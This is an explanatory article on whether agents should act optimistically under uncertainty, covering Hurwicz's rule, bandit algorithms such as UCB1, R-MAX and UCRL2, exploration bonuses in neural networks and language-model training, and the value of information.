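# Should an AI agent adopt optimistic assumptions in order to act well under uncertainty?

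## What it means for an agent to assume the best

An agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a person, a company, a robot, or a chess program. Most agents have to act before they know what their actions will lead to, so they need a way to evaluate options they have never tried. An agent can assume that an untried option will turn out well, assume that it will turn out badly, or weigh the good and bad outcomes by how likely they are, which is the standard advice in economics.

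The question comes up in several fields. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence where programs learn by trial and error from rewards, researchers have deliberately built optimistic agents and proved theorems about them. Decision theorists have had formal rules for optimists and pessimists since at least the early 1950s. Philosophers of belief ask whether someone may believe more than the evidence supports because the belief would be useful.

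### Some terms

A credence is the probability an agent gives to a claim. The expected value of an action is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so a ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 10.

A world-model is a hypothesis about what will follow from each action the agent could take. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), a paper on cautious agents, a world-model takes the full history so far and the agent's next action as input, and outputs probabilities for what the agent will observe and what reward it will get. The agent normally considers many world-models at once and has a credence in each. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation.

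Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, a list of actions, the probability that each action moves the agent from one state to another, and the rewards. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, that an agent that knows all these numbers can compute the best policy, provided the states and actions are few enough to list. Typically the agent does not know them, so it has to explore, which means taking an action partly to learn from it and giving up some immediate reward to do so. Regret is the reward an agent loses over time compared with always acting as well as possible.

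### A problem with 100 days

Suppose an agent has 100 days of work ahead and a method that yields 0.6 a day. A new method comes along. There is a 10% chance that it yields 1 a day, and otherwise it yields 0. One day's trial settles the matter, and the agent can switch back the next morning. The totals over the 100 days are:

| | New method works (10%) | New method fails (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old method | 60 | 60 |
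| Try the new one for a day, then use the better | 100 | 59.4 |

An optimist compares the best cases, 100 for the new method and 60 for the old, and tries the new one. A pessimist compares the worst cases, 59.4 and 60, and keeps the old one. An agent that maximizes expected value also tries the new method, because 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 59.4 = 63.46, which is more than 60. By never trying it, the pessimist avoids a regret of 0.6 if the new method fails but risks a regret of 40 if it would have worked. These figures would be very different if the agent could not switch back.

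The optimist and the expected-value agent behave alike here, but they behave differently when few days remain. With 14 days left, trying the new method is still slightly better in expectation than keeping the known one, at 8.42 against 8.4. With 13 days left it is slightly worse, at 7.78 against 7.8. The expected-value agent tries the new method only when enough days remain for the expected later gains to outweigh the expected loss on the day of the trial. The optimist would try it even on the last day, because it prefers a possible 1 to a certain 0.6.

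### Four things that go by the name of optimism

In everyday speech, optimism is a belief, or a tendency to believe, that a good outcome is more likely than the evidence supports. If the evidence supports a 10% chance that the new method will work and the agent believes the chance is 50%, the agent is an optimist in this sense and is also mistaken about the world.

But an agent can keep its credences in line with the evidence and still act optimistically, because the optimism can sit in its decision rule. Optimism in the face of uncertainty means acting as if the best world-model still compatible with the data were true. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, set out the rule next to its main rival. Write V(π, ν) for the value of following policy π if world-model ν is true. The two agents then choose as follows:

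- Expected value: pick the π that maximises the sum of w(ν) × V(π, ν) over all the world-models, where w(ν) is the agent's credence in ν.
- Optimism: pick the π that maximises the largest V(π, ν) to be found among the plausible world-models.

The optimist's formula does not include the credences w(ν), so a world-model's probability makes no difference once the model is on the list. The agent can still use the credences earlier, when it decides which world-models are plausible enough to stay on the list.

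Assuming the best is quite different from simply holding an optimistic belief, as betting shows. Sunehag and Hutter prove that an agent who satisfies their axioms for "rational optimism" acts as though it had a set of probability distributions, and accepts a bet if any one of them makes the bet favourable. Suppose a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a bet on either side wins 0.9 or loses 1. The optimist accepts a bet on heads because it has a positive expected value if the chance of heads is 0.6, and accepts a bet on tails because the same is true if the chance of heads is 0.4. No single credence makes both bets favourable. If the agent held both at once, it would lose 0.1 for certain, which is the classic sign of irrationality in betting arguments. Sunehag and Hutter answer that their agent takes one bet at a time and may learn the outcome only by betting, so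 what it learns early can raise its later earnings. This answer works only if the agent has later opportunities to use what it learns.

Programmers often get a similar effect with less computation by using an exploration bonus. The agent adds a bonus to the value of an option it knows little about, and the bonus shrinks as data come in. In a simple version described by Murphy, the bonus is 1 divided by the square root of the number of visits to a state: 1 after the first visit, 0.5 after the fourth, 0.1 after the hundredth. (Algorithms that use upper confidence bounds work on the same principle.) In the 100-day problem, an agent that looked only one day ahead would expect 0.1 from the new method and 0.6 from the old one, so it would try the new one only with a bonus above 0.5. If the new method then yields nothing, the agent goes back to the old one once the bonus drops below 0.6.

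A fourth notion, which philosophers call acceptance, is treating a claim as true for the purposes of a task, whether or not one believes it. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, gives the classic description, in which a person takes a proposition as a premise in practical deliberation and action. According to Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, practical pressures can make it reasonable for a person to accept something in one context but not in another. He distinguishes this from merely supposing or pretending. Someone running the one-day trial might accept that the new method works while setting it up, clearing the space and ordering materials as if for the full 100 days, yet leave the old equipment plugged in. That evening, the same person would draw up a budget without relying on that premise.

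All of these agents try the new method on the first morning, so an observer could not yet tell them apart. But if they were asked how likely the method is to work, only the agent with the inflated credence would give a figure above 10%. A colleague who relied on that forecast would plan around the same error. The agents that act on a rule, a bonus or a working premise can still give an honest forecast.

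### Optimism about the untried, and overconfidence

Optimism about an untried option can be confused with excessive faith in a plan already under way because both look like hopefulness, but experience affects them differently.

An agent that is optimistic about untried options assumes the best that its data allow, and trying one gives it more data. In the 100-day problem, this optimism lasts exactly one day if the new method fails. The agent sees a yield of 0, rules out the world-model in which the method works, and returns to the old method, which yields 0.6 a day, so the mistake reduces its total yield by 0.6.

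Overconfidence means giving success a higher probability than its actual frequency, so that the error persists across cases. It is a failure of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. If an agent faces 100 problems like this one, the new method will work in about ten of them, so an agent that starts each problem 50% sure of success is overconfident. A single day's trial settles the problem at hand, but it doesn't correct the agent's estimate for the next problem unless the agent also records how often the method works. An overconfident agent may also dismiss the trial's result. If it explains the first day's zero as bad luck and persists for another 20 days, it gives up 12 units, and an optimistic rule of the kind Sunehag and Hutter describe would not have called for those extra days.

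Overconfidence can also stop an agent from trying anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI system designed to track its own uncertainty, describes one way this error arises. Several explanations usually fit the same observations, and a system that fails to represent its uncertainty over them can make predictions that are both wrong and too confident. The agent with the old method, for example, might settle on one explanation of its steady 0.6, that nothing better exists, and so give the new method a 1% chance when 10% would be right. A trial then seems to be worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 59.4, or about 59.8. That is less than the 60 it expects from the old method, so it doesn't try the new one and forgoes an expected gain of 3.46. It behaves just as the pessimist does, but because it is too confident in its current plan.

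### Hurwicz's rule

So far the optimist has looked only at best cases and the pessimist only at worst cases. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that covers both of them and everything in between. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), an essay on the rule's history and logic, explains that he meant it for situations in which the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities at all. The agent picks a number α (alpha) between 0 and 1 and scores each option like this:

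score = α × best case + (1 − α) × worst case

The value of α ranges from 0 for a pure pessimist to 1 for a pure optimist. In the 100-day problem, trying the new method scores 59.4 + 40.6α and not trying it scores 60, so only an almost pure pessimist, with an α below about 0.015, would turn the trial down.

Sunehag and Hutter give an example that goes the other way. One option has a wide range of possible returns, from 0.2 to 0.85, and another has a narrow range, from 0.7 to 0.8. Their optimist takes the wide option because its best case is higher. Under Hurwicz's rule, the wide option scores 0.2 + 0.65α and the narrow one 0.7 + 0.1α, so the wide one scores higher only if α exceeds about 0.91. In both problems, the threshold is the worst-case loss from taking the chance, divided by the sum of that loss and the best-case gain, which is 0.6/40.6 for the trial and 0.5/0.55 for the wide option.

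Sunehag and Hutter concede that an expected-value agent would not choose the wide option if it regarded every return within each range as equally likely, since the wide option would then average 0.525 and the narrow one 0.75. They defend the wide option for an agent whose choice is one in a long sequence, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose one try reveals the wide option's true return permanently, and count the narrow option as a steady 0.75. The try loses 0.225 on average. There is about a 15% chance that the wide option turns out better than 0.75, and in that case it is better by 0.05 on average, so the expected gain is a little under 0.008 for every later round. The agent therefore needs about 30 further rounds to recover the loss on average, and with fewer than that the optimistic choice leaves it worse off.

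They also use intervals to distinguish optimism from curiosity. Some algorithms have phases in which they pick the most uncertain option. In such a phase, an algorithm choosing between a return of 0 to 0.3 and a return of 0.7 to 0.8 picks the first because its range is wider, even though its best case is worse than the second's worst case. An optimist would pick the second, and so would a Hurwicz agent with any value of α.

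The weak point of Hurwicz's rule is that it ignores every payoff between an option's best and worst. Suppose there are three possible states of the world, and option A pays 0, 0 and 1 in them while option B pays 0, 1 and 1. B is better in the middle state and equal in the others, but the rule ranks the two equal because they have the same best case and the same worst case. The 2020 essay shows that this problem is hard to avoid without using probabilities. It assumes that it makes no difference which state carries which payoff, and that two states can be counted as one when each option pays the same in both. Then A is as good as an option C that pays 1, 1 and 0, because merging the first two states leaves a choice between "0, 1" and "1, 0". C is B with its payoffs rearranged, so A is also as good as B. This contradicts the seemingly modest principle that an option which is never worse and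 sometimes better must be preferred. Arrow and Hurwicz, in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (online edition 2011), treat the same problem of choosing when the state of nature is wholly unknown.

When there are only two outcomes, α plays the same role in the calculation as a credence. An agent with an α of 0.1 values the one-day trial at 63.46, exactly as the expected-value agent does. But Hurwicz's α reflects the agent's attitude, whereas a credence depends on evidence. Beard, Butts and Gu (2023), in *Feeling Optimistic?*, built α into a route-planning program for robots, where it sets the mix of the highest and lowest expected values across a set of plausible models. In one simulated tunnel, planners with α at 0 avoided unknown areas and got stuck beside a small reward, while planners with α at 1 explored and collected a larger one. No single setting was best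 everywhere. Cautious planners made good use of what they knew when the environment was fairly certain, and optimistic planners did better when each observation carried little information.

Lee and Walrand (2009), in *Optimism in Games with Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty*, let players choose their own degree of optimism, α. In one of their games, two firms each decide how much to produce, knowing their own costs but only a range for their rival's. An optimistic firm assumes that its rival will produce little, so it produces more, and the rival, allowing for this, produces less. When costs are low enough, optimism is therefore each firm's best choice whatever the other does, and this advantage doesn't depend on learning. In the symmetric version of the game, two pessimistic firms would each earn more than two optimistic ones, but neither has a reason to stay pessimistic.

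## The case for optimism as a way to explore

An agent that acts on the best plausible world-model either does well or learns something. If the rewards are as good as the model implies, the agent is already acting as well as it can. If they fall short, the agent has evidence against the model and moves on to the next most favourable one. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) prove in *R-max* that their optimistic agent's policy "is always either optimal or it leads to efficient learning". Programmers had used optimism for years without such a proof, and a 1996 survey of the field discussed it under the heading "Ad-Hoc Techniques".

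Pessimistic mistakes don't correct themselves in this way. An agent that wrongly thinks an untried option is bad avoids it, so it never sees the evidence that would change its mind.

### How a greedy agent gets stuck

A greedy agent, which always picks the option with the highest average reward so far, can make this mistake without being pessimistic. Suppose it tries two slot machines once each, one that pays 1 with probability 0.5 and one that pays 1 with probability 0.7. With probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, the worse machine pays and the better one does not, so their averages are 1 and 0. The worse machine's average will then drift down towards 0.5, but it can never reach 0 because the machine has already paid once. The agent therefore never returns to the better machine and loses an average of 0.2 per play. This outcome alone reduces the agent's expected reward by 0.03 per play, which is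 300 over 10,000 plays and 30,000 over a million.

A common fix is to make the agent choose at random on a fixed fraction of plays. If that fraction is 10%, the agent will eventually find the better machine, but it will also keep playing the worse one on 5% of plays, long after it has enough data to tell them apart. It therefore loses an average of 0.01 per play forever. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, point out that regret under any fixed rate of random play grows in proportion to the number of plays. They show that the agent can do much better if this rate falls in proportion to 1 divided by the number of plays. But to set the rate properly, the programmer has to know roughly how much the average payoffs of the best two machines differ, which is part of what the agent was supposed to find out.

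### Upper confidence bounds

Auer and colleagues' optimistic rule, UCB1, needs no such knowledge. ("UCB" stands for upper confidence bound.) It assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. After t plays in total, the agent gives each option an index and plays the option whose index is highest:

index = observed mean + √(2 ln t / n)

Here n is the number of times the agent has played that option. The second term is an exploration bonus, and its size comes from a standard result in probability, the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound. If n independent rewards between 0 and 1 come from a source with true mean μ, the probability that their average falls short of μ by c or more is at most e^(−2nc²). When c equals the bonus, √(2 ln t / n), the exponent becomes −4 ln t, and the probability is at most 1/t⁴. At t = 100 that is one in 100 million. The true mean therefore hardly ever exceeds the index, and an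 agent that chooses by the index treats every option as about as good as the data allow.

Suppose that after 100 plays the agent has the following record:

| | Plays | Observed mean | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 80 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Option B | 20 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.18 |

A greedy agent plays A, but UCB1 plays B because B's average comes from only 20 tries, which leaves much more room for error than A's 80. The bonus is generous, since it lifts B's index to 1.18, higher than any real mean could be. If B's average stays at 0.50, the agent plays B 29 more times before B's index drops to 0.945, just under A's 0.949, and then goes back to A.

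The same bound explains why regret grows so slowly. Call the difference between the best option's true mean and a worse option's true mean Δ. UCB1 plays the worse option only if the best option has had very bad luck, or the worse option has had very good luck, or the worse option's bonus is still at least half of Δ. The two kinds of luck are so improbable that together they account for only a few plays, however long the agent goes on. The bonus drops below half of Δ once the agent has played the worse option more than 8 ln t / Δ² times. Over T plays, then, the expected number of plays of the worse option is at most

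8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3.

For the two slot machines, where Δ is 0.2, this comes to about 1,846 plays out of 10,000 and 2,767 out of a million. At 0.2 per play, the loss is at most 369 in the first case and 553 in the second. The guarantee is no better than the greedy agent's loss of 300 over 10,000 plays, but it is more than 50 times better than the greedy agent's loss of 30,000 over a million, so optimism takes many plays to become worthwhile here.

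Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no agent can improve on logarithmic growth in general. For these two machines, their lower limit is about 11.5 ln T plays of the worse one, while UCB1's bound is 200 ln T. One reason for the difference, according to *A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2011), is that UCB1's bound depends only on the gap between the means and ignores the rest of the reward distributions. UCB2, a more complicated version by Auer and colleagues, lowers the bound to close to 12.5 ln T.

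Auer and colleagues also ran their rules on seven sets of machines, for 100,000 plays each, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Random exploration at a falling rate almost always did best when they tuned it to the machines, but it deteriorated quickly with poor tuning, and no single setting worked for all seven sets. A refined version of UCB1, for which they could not prove a bound, came close to the tuned random explorer in most cases without needing any tuning. In problems as simple as these, a well-informed random explorer can beat an optimistic one, but optimism has the practical advantage of working without prior knowledge of the problem.

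### Why long tasks favour optimism

Random exploration does far worse when a reward comes only after many correct moves. For example, a task might have 20 stages in a row, with two actions at each. One action leads to the next stage, and the other ends the episode with no reward. The only reward comes after the last stage. An agent that chooses at random reaches it with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. A greedy agent whose estimates all start at zero does no better, because it has no reason to prefer either action until its first success.

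An optimist starts by assuming that each of the 40 state-action pairs (20 stages with two actions each) will earn the highest possible reward. When an action ends the episode, the agent lowers its estimate for that action to zero and doesn't take it again. Each failed episode therefore rules out one of the 20 wrong moves, so the agent fails at most 20 times. With 30 stages, the optimist would fail at most 30 times, while the random agent would succeed about once in a billion episodes. The optimist does better because it tests the sequence one action at a time and remembers the results, instead of having to guess the whole sequence by luck. This works only if the agent can tell the stages apart and a wrong move does nothing worse than end the episode.

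### R-MAX

Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-MAX algorithm applies this reasoning to any Markov decision process with finitely many states, including those where actions have uncertain results.

1. The agent starts with a fictitious model. In it, every action in every state pays the maximum reward, Rmax, and leads to an imaginary state where the maximum goes on forever.
2. The agent computes the best policy for the next T steps according to this model, and follows it.
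3. It records what happens. Once it has tried an action in a given state often enough, it marks that pair as known and replaces the fiction with the frequencies it has observed.
4. Each time a pair becomes known, the agent computes a new policy.

The agent always pursues the highest reward in its model. Because the model overrates unknown state-action pairs, this leads the agent to try them without ever deciding to explore.

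The proof compares the fictitious model with the real task. Apart from small estimation errors, the two differ only at unknown pairs, so the agent's average reward in the model exceeds its real average reward by at most Rmax times the probability of visiting an unknown pair. The reward in the model is also at least as high as the best achievable in reality. Therefore, over any T steps, either the agent's expected average reward is within α of the best, or the agent has a probability of at least α/Rmax of visiting an unknown pair. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and α set to 0.1, the agent is either within 0.1 of the best or has at least a 10% chance of learning something. The learning must eventually end, because there are finitely many pairs and each becomes known after a finite number of visits.

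Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude that, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, the agent's average reward gets close to the best achievable in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, T and the precision required. The result also covers games against an opponent. An opponent can keep the agent from learning only by keeping it among known pairs, where its estimates are accurate and it therefore already does well.

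The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The agent must recognise which state it is in, and it must know Rmax in advance, although Brafman and Tennenholtz believe they could drop the second requirement. T must be long enough for the best policy's average reward to settle near its long-run level. An agent that doesn't know T can try T = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The result is mainly of interest when the agent can get from any state to any other. If a first wrong move can trap the agent somewhere bad permanently, no learner without prior knowledge can be expected to avoid it.

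A polynomial number of tries can also be very large. With 20 states, a T of 20, rewards up to 1 and a precision of 0.1, the formula requires the agent to try each pair about four trillion times before treating it as known. In the 20-stage task, one try was enough because the outcomes were certain.

### UCRL2

R-MAX treats a pair as wholly unknown until the count reaches the threshold, so it makes no use of partial evidence about where an action leads. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with UCRL2, which does for Markov decision processes roughly what UCB1 does for slot machines. It works in episodes:

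1. From its records, the agent computes the average reward of each action in each state, and how often each next state followed.
2. It puts a margin around each estimate, which narrows with the square root of the number of tries. Every Markov decision process within these margins counts as plausible.
3. It looks for the plausible process with the highest achievable average reward. To find it, the agent raises every reward to the top of its margin and, for each action, shifts as much probability as the margin allows from the worst next states to the best one.
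4. It follows the best policy for that process until it has taken some action in some state as many times in this episode as in all earlier episodes together. Then a new episode begins.

The true process is almost certainly among the plausible ones, so the optimistic estimate of the achievable reward is at least about as high as the true value. The agent's loss in an episode therefore cannot be much larger than the amount by which it overestimates its own policy's reward, and that amount shrinks as the margins narrow.

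Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most

34 × D × S × √(A × T × ln(T/δ)),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. D is the diameter, meaning the average number of steps it takes to get between the two states that are furthest apart, by the quickest route. Total regret grows with the square root of time, apart from the logarithm, so the loss per step tends to zero. R-MAX's guarantee translates into regret that grows at best as T to the power 2/3, which is faster. UCRL2 also copes with a task that changes a limited number of times, provided that the agent starts afresh on a suitable schedule.

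The essential assumption is that the diameter, D, is finite. A learner that tries a bad action may need up to D steps to get back to a good part of the task, and if there is no way back, D is infinite and so is the bound. Even with a finite diameter, such as 20 in a task with 20 states and two actions, Jaksch and colleagues' formula guarantees an average loss below 0.1 per step (with 95% probability) only after about two trillion steps. This is a worst-case figure, and an agent may learn much faster on a particular task.

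Jaksch and colleagues also show that every algorithm has a regret of at least 0.015 × √(D × S × A × T) on some task, so UCRL2's dependence on the size of the task is too high by a factor of about √(D × S). Later optimistic algorithms closed this gap. According to *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026), Boone and Zhang's 2024 algorithm was the first of these to match the lower limit up to logarithmic factors while being practical to compute and needing no prior knowledge of the task. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) also lists algorithms with good bounds that use Thompson sampling instead of optimism, so the agent acts on a world-model drawn at random according to its credences. An algorithm with a good bound on total regret can still behave unevenly. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision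 Processes* (2025) finds that single runs of UCRL2-type algorithms contain spells of sub-optimal play that get longer and longer, and it offers a variant that keeps them short.

### Is it rational?

These results show that optimism is effective under certain conditions. Decision theorists would still object that a rational agent maximises expected value. Sunehag and Hutter reply by loosening the axioms that lead to that conclusion. Their axioms concern bets, and the "other side" of a bet is the same bet with all gains and losses reversed.

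| Strict axioms | Loosened axioms |
|---|---|
| The agent accepts or rejects every bet. | The agent accepts or rejects every bet, and never does both. |
| It accepts a bet exactly when it rejects the other side. | If it rejects a bet, it accepts the other side. It may also accept both sides. |
| If it accepts two bets, it accepts their sum. | If it rejects two bets, it rejects their sum. |
| It accepts any sure profit. | It rejects any sure loss. |

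An agent that satisfies the strict axioms acts on a single set of probabilities and maximises expected value. Under the loosened axioms, an agent can be willing to take either side of the coin bet described earlier. It doesn't have to take both sides at once, because the rule about sums applies only to bets that the agent rejects.

This permits optimism but doesn't recommend it. Sunehag and Hutter note that swapping "accept" and "reject" in the loosened axioms gives an equally good set of axioms for pessimists. They argue for optimism because agents have to learn and cannot plan far enough ahead. They regard the strict axioms as appropriate for an agent that can work out the best plan for its entire life, which no agent can do in a complicated world.

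One of their examples is a corridor of six rooms. Each step spent in the first room pays 0, and each step in the next four costs 1. In the last room, each step either pays 1 or costs 1, and the agent doesn't know which. Suppose it thinks the two equally likely and discounts each future step by a factor of 0.9. Walking to the end is worth about 3.1 if the last room is good and about −6.1 if it is bad and the agent has to walk back. The average is −1.5, so an expected-value agent stays in the first room forever, while an optimist sets off. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two values are about 92 and −8.6, and the expected-value agent sets off too. If the designer cares about the long run but the agent can only plan for the short run, optimism makes up for that limit. If the designer's discount factor is also 0.9, setting off is worse in expectation than staying.

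Sunehag and Hutter's other argument is a set of error bounds. In the simplest case, the agent has a finite list of M world-models, each of which predicts exactly what will happen, and one of them is true. The agent picks the model with the highest achievable reward and acts on it until an observation contradicts it. It then discards every refuted model and picks again. While the chosen model predicts correctly, the agent receives the reward that the model implies, which is at least as much as the best policy would earn in the true world. The agent can therefore fall short only in the stretch just before a contradiction, and at most M − 1 contradictions can occur. With 100 models, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the agent falls short by more than the tolerance on at most about 46 steps per contradiction, or about 4,560 steps in total.

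A bound that grows with the number of models is not much use if there are millions of them, so Sunehag and Hutter let the agent build its models out of "laws", each of which predicts only part of what the agent will observe. If the world consists of 20 fixed yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible worlds but only 40 laws, two for each feature. The agent can be wrong about at most 20 of them, which brings the bound down to about 920 steps. The saving is the same as in the 20-stage task because each failure again eliminates a component and every model that contains it.

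When outcomes are partly random, no observation refutes a model outright, so the agent instead drops any model that gives the observed history a much lower probability than the best model does. Sunehag and Hutter prove that such an agent very probably ends up acting almost as well as possible. They bound the number of its errors only for an agent that considers just the next reward, but they conjecture that the bound holds more widely. All of these bounds compare the agent's performance with what it can still achieve from its current position, so an agent can satisfy them even if it ruins its prospects early on.

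### Exploration bonuses in neural networks

UCB1, R-MAX and UCRL2 all count how often the agent has been in a situation. A robot with a camera never sees exactly the same image twice, so every count would be 1. Deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks make the agent's estimates, therefore needs a substitute for counting. Burda and colleagues developed a popular one, random network distillation. One network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to reproduce the first one's output on everything the agent encounters. The second network makes small errors on familiar inputs and large ones on new inputs, so the programmer can use the size of the error as an exploration bonus.

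This bonus is less closely tied to optimism than UCB1's. Auer and colleagues chose the size of UCB1's bonus so that the index would rarely fall below the true mean reward. Prediction error measures how unfamiliar something is, but it doesn't limit how rewarding the thing could be. UCB1's guarantees therefore don't apply, and an agent may spend its time on novelties that cannot lead to reward.

The standard example is an agent watching a television that shows random noise. Every picture is new, so the bonus never runs out. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes the problem to confusing uncertainty that comes from randomness in the environment with uncertainty that comes from the agent's ignorance. More data can reduce only the second kind.

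*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measured the effect in a small grid world with one noisy room. An agent with a random-network bonus spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent that had learned to reach a single goal without such a bonus. It also visited 91% of the noisy version's 371 states, while the other agent visited 36%. The noise harmed task performance less than these figures suggest, lowering the first agent's success rate by about 11% and the second's by about 8%.

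The remedy in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* is to reward learning progress. The agent gets a bonus when its predictions improve, so it soon stops getting one for watching noise, which never becomes more predictable. *CIG* (2026) rewards information gain, or how much an observation teaches the agent. It also uses a harder test, in which the random picture changes only when the agent takes a particular action. The agent can then produce new pictures at any time but still can't predict them.

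Even without noise, an exploration bonus can do harm if it fades too slowly. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a persistent bonus keeps the agent exploring what it already understands. The bonus also changes the task, because the agent maximises the reward plus the bonus.

### Exploration bonuses for language models

Since 2025, researchers have tried many such bonuses when training language models to reason. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. This training can't reinforce a solution that the model never writes, so it can get stuck much as the greedy agent does.

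In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) compared a model in training with its untrained original, letting both produce the same number of answers to the same mathematics questions. The model in training solved questions faster at first but solved fewer in the end. As it concentrated on the answers that worked, it also began to give less varied answers to questions it had not yet solved.

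Their first remedy was close to UCB1. Each final answer earned a bonus of 1 divided by the square root of the number of times the model had already given it to that question. Counting answers is practical because the model gives fewer than 50 different ones per question on average, even over many attempts. With the bonus, the model consistently solved more of the training questions, but its results on test questions improved significantly in only one combination of model and dataset. Song and colleagues attribute this to bonuses wasted on leading the model to repeat wrong answers. UCB gives a bonus because a slot machine that has paid badly may just have been unlucky and can be worth another try, whereas an answer that the checker has marked wrong will always be wrong.

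They then subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer that the model has given fewer than four times gets a positive bonus, and one that it has given more than four times gets a penalty. They switch the bonus off when all the answers in a batch are correct, since it would otherwise penalise the model for being right. Averaged over four sets of test problems, this version beat ordinary training on nearly every measure of success rate, from one attempt to 32.

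Other designs reward unusual reasoning as well as unusual answers. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) computes its bonus from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, so no extra networks need training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a version of this method. It compresses each response's hidden states to 256 numbers and gives a larger bonus when those numbers point in a direction that few other responses to the same prompt share. The bonus has a weight of only 0.1 in the total reward. *CDE* (2025) rewards responses to which the model assigned low probability, and it caps the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward. Without a cap, the model might learn to write improbable nonsense or never settle on a good way of answering.

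Even a moderate bonus can damage a language model. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, added a random-network bonus to ordinary training on mathematics. The model's answers became more varied, but it did slightly worse on mathematics and on tests of general knowledge and ability. They point out that the reward covers only a small part of a language model's knowledge. A model could lose most of what it learned from Wikipedia and still score well on mathematics, so the training would not correct the loss.

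Punjwani and Goldblum let a separate copy of the model do the exploring. This explorer gets a bonus for novelty, but only when its answer is correct. A filter then discards solutions that are wrong, repetitive or too long, and keeps the shortest remaining one for each problem, up to 500 in all. A fresh copy of the original model, the student, learns from these solutions and then trains in the ordinary way, without the bonus. They tested three models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. When the explorer and student together received as much reinforcement learning as a model trained by a standard method, the student did better, both with one attempt per problem and with 64. The students also did better than models trained by the standard method for four times as long. The gains levelled off at about three explorers and four rounds of the procedure.

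In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) build what they call optimistic exploration into the objective. Their method scores a set of responses together, on the group's accuracy and the variety of its reasoning. It increases the share of problems the model solves at least once in several attempts.

This kind of training may limit what any bonus can achieve. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models the training as a shift of probability among solution strategies the original model already has. It proves that, with one stated exception, any such shift that raises the success rate on the first attempt lowers it at some larger number of attempts. A bonus can improve on ordinary training at both only when ordinary training has made a worse trade-off than necessary. Punjwani and Goldblum's results are compatible with this, because they measured their gains at 1 and 64 attempts against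 ordinary training, not the original model.

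## The case for weighing possibilities by their probability

A Bayesian agent revises its credences as evidence comes in and follows the policy with the highest expected value over all the time it has left. That expected value accounts for what the agent might learn and how it would respond, so it already includes the benefit of exploring, and an exploration bonus would count that benefit twice. Without a bonus, the agent already explores exactly as much as is worthwhile by its own credences.

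### The value of information

In the 100-day problem, an agent that had to pick one method for the whole period would keep the old one, which yields 60 in total against an expected 10 for the new one. Now suppose someone tells the agent beforehand whether the new method works. The agent has a 10% chance of learning that it does and getting 100, and a 90% chance of learning that it doesn't and getting 60. The expected total is 64, which is 4 more than without the information. A one-day trial provides the same information but reduces the total by 0.6 if the method fails, or by 0.54 on average. The expected net gain is therefore 3.46, which brings the expected total to the 63.46 calculated earlier.

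The value of information is the amount by which it raises the expected value of the agent's choice. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has a negative value. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Write P(k) for the probability that an observation has result k, and V(j, k) for the expected value of act j given that result. The agent can choose now or look first:

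- Choosing now: the largest value, over all acts j, of the sum of P(k) × V(j, k) over the results.
- Looking first: the sum over the results of P(k) × the largest V(j, k) for that result.

Looking before acting can't be worse than acting right away, because an agent that has looked can still do what it would have done anyway. Looking is better whenever no single act is best under every result. If the agent would do the same thing whatever it found, the information would be worth nothing.

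Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931. One of her examples is a playing card placed face down. For someone who knows only that it came from a full pack, the chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. For someone who notices a mark on its back and knows that a fifth of the marked cards are court cards, the chance is 1/5. Both figures are correct on the evidence used, but a person who bets on the better-informed figure can expect to win at least as much as one who bets on the other.

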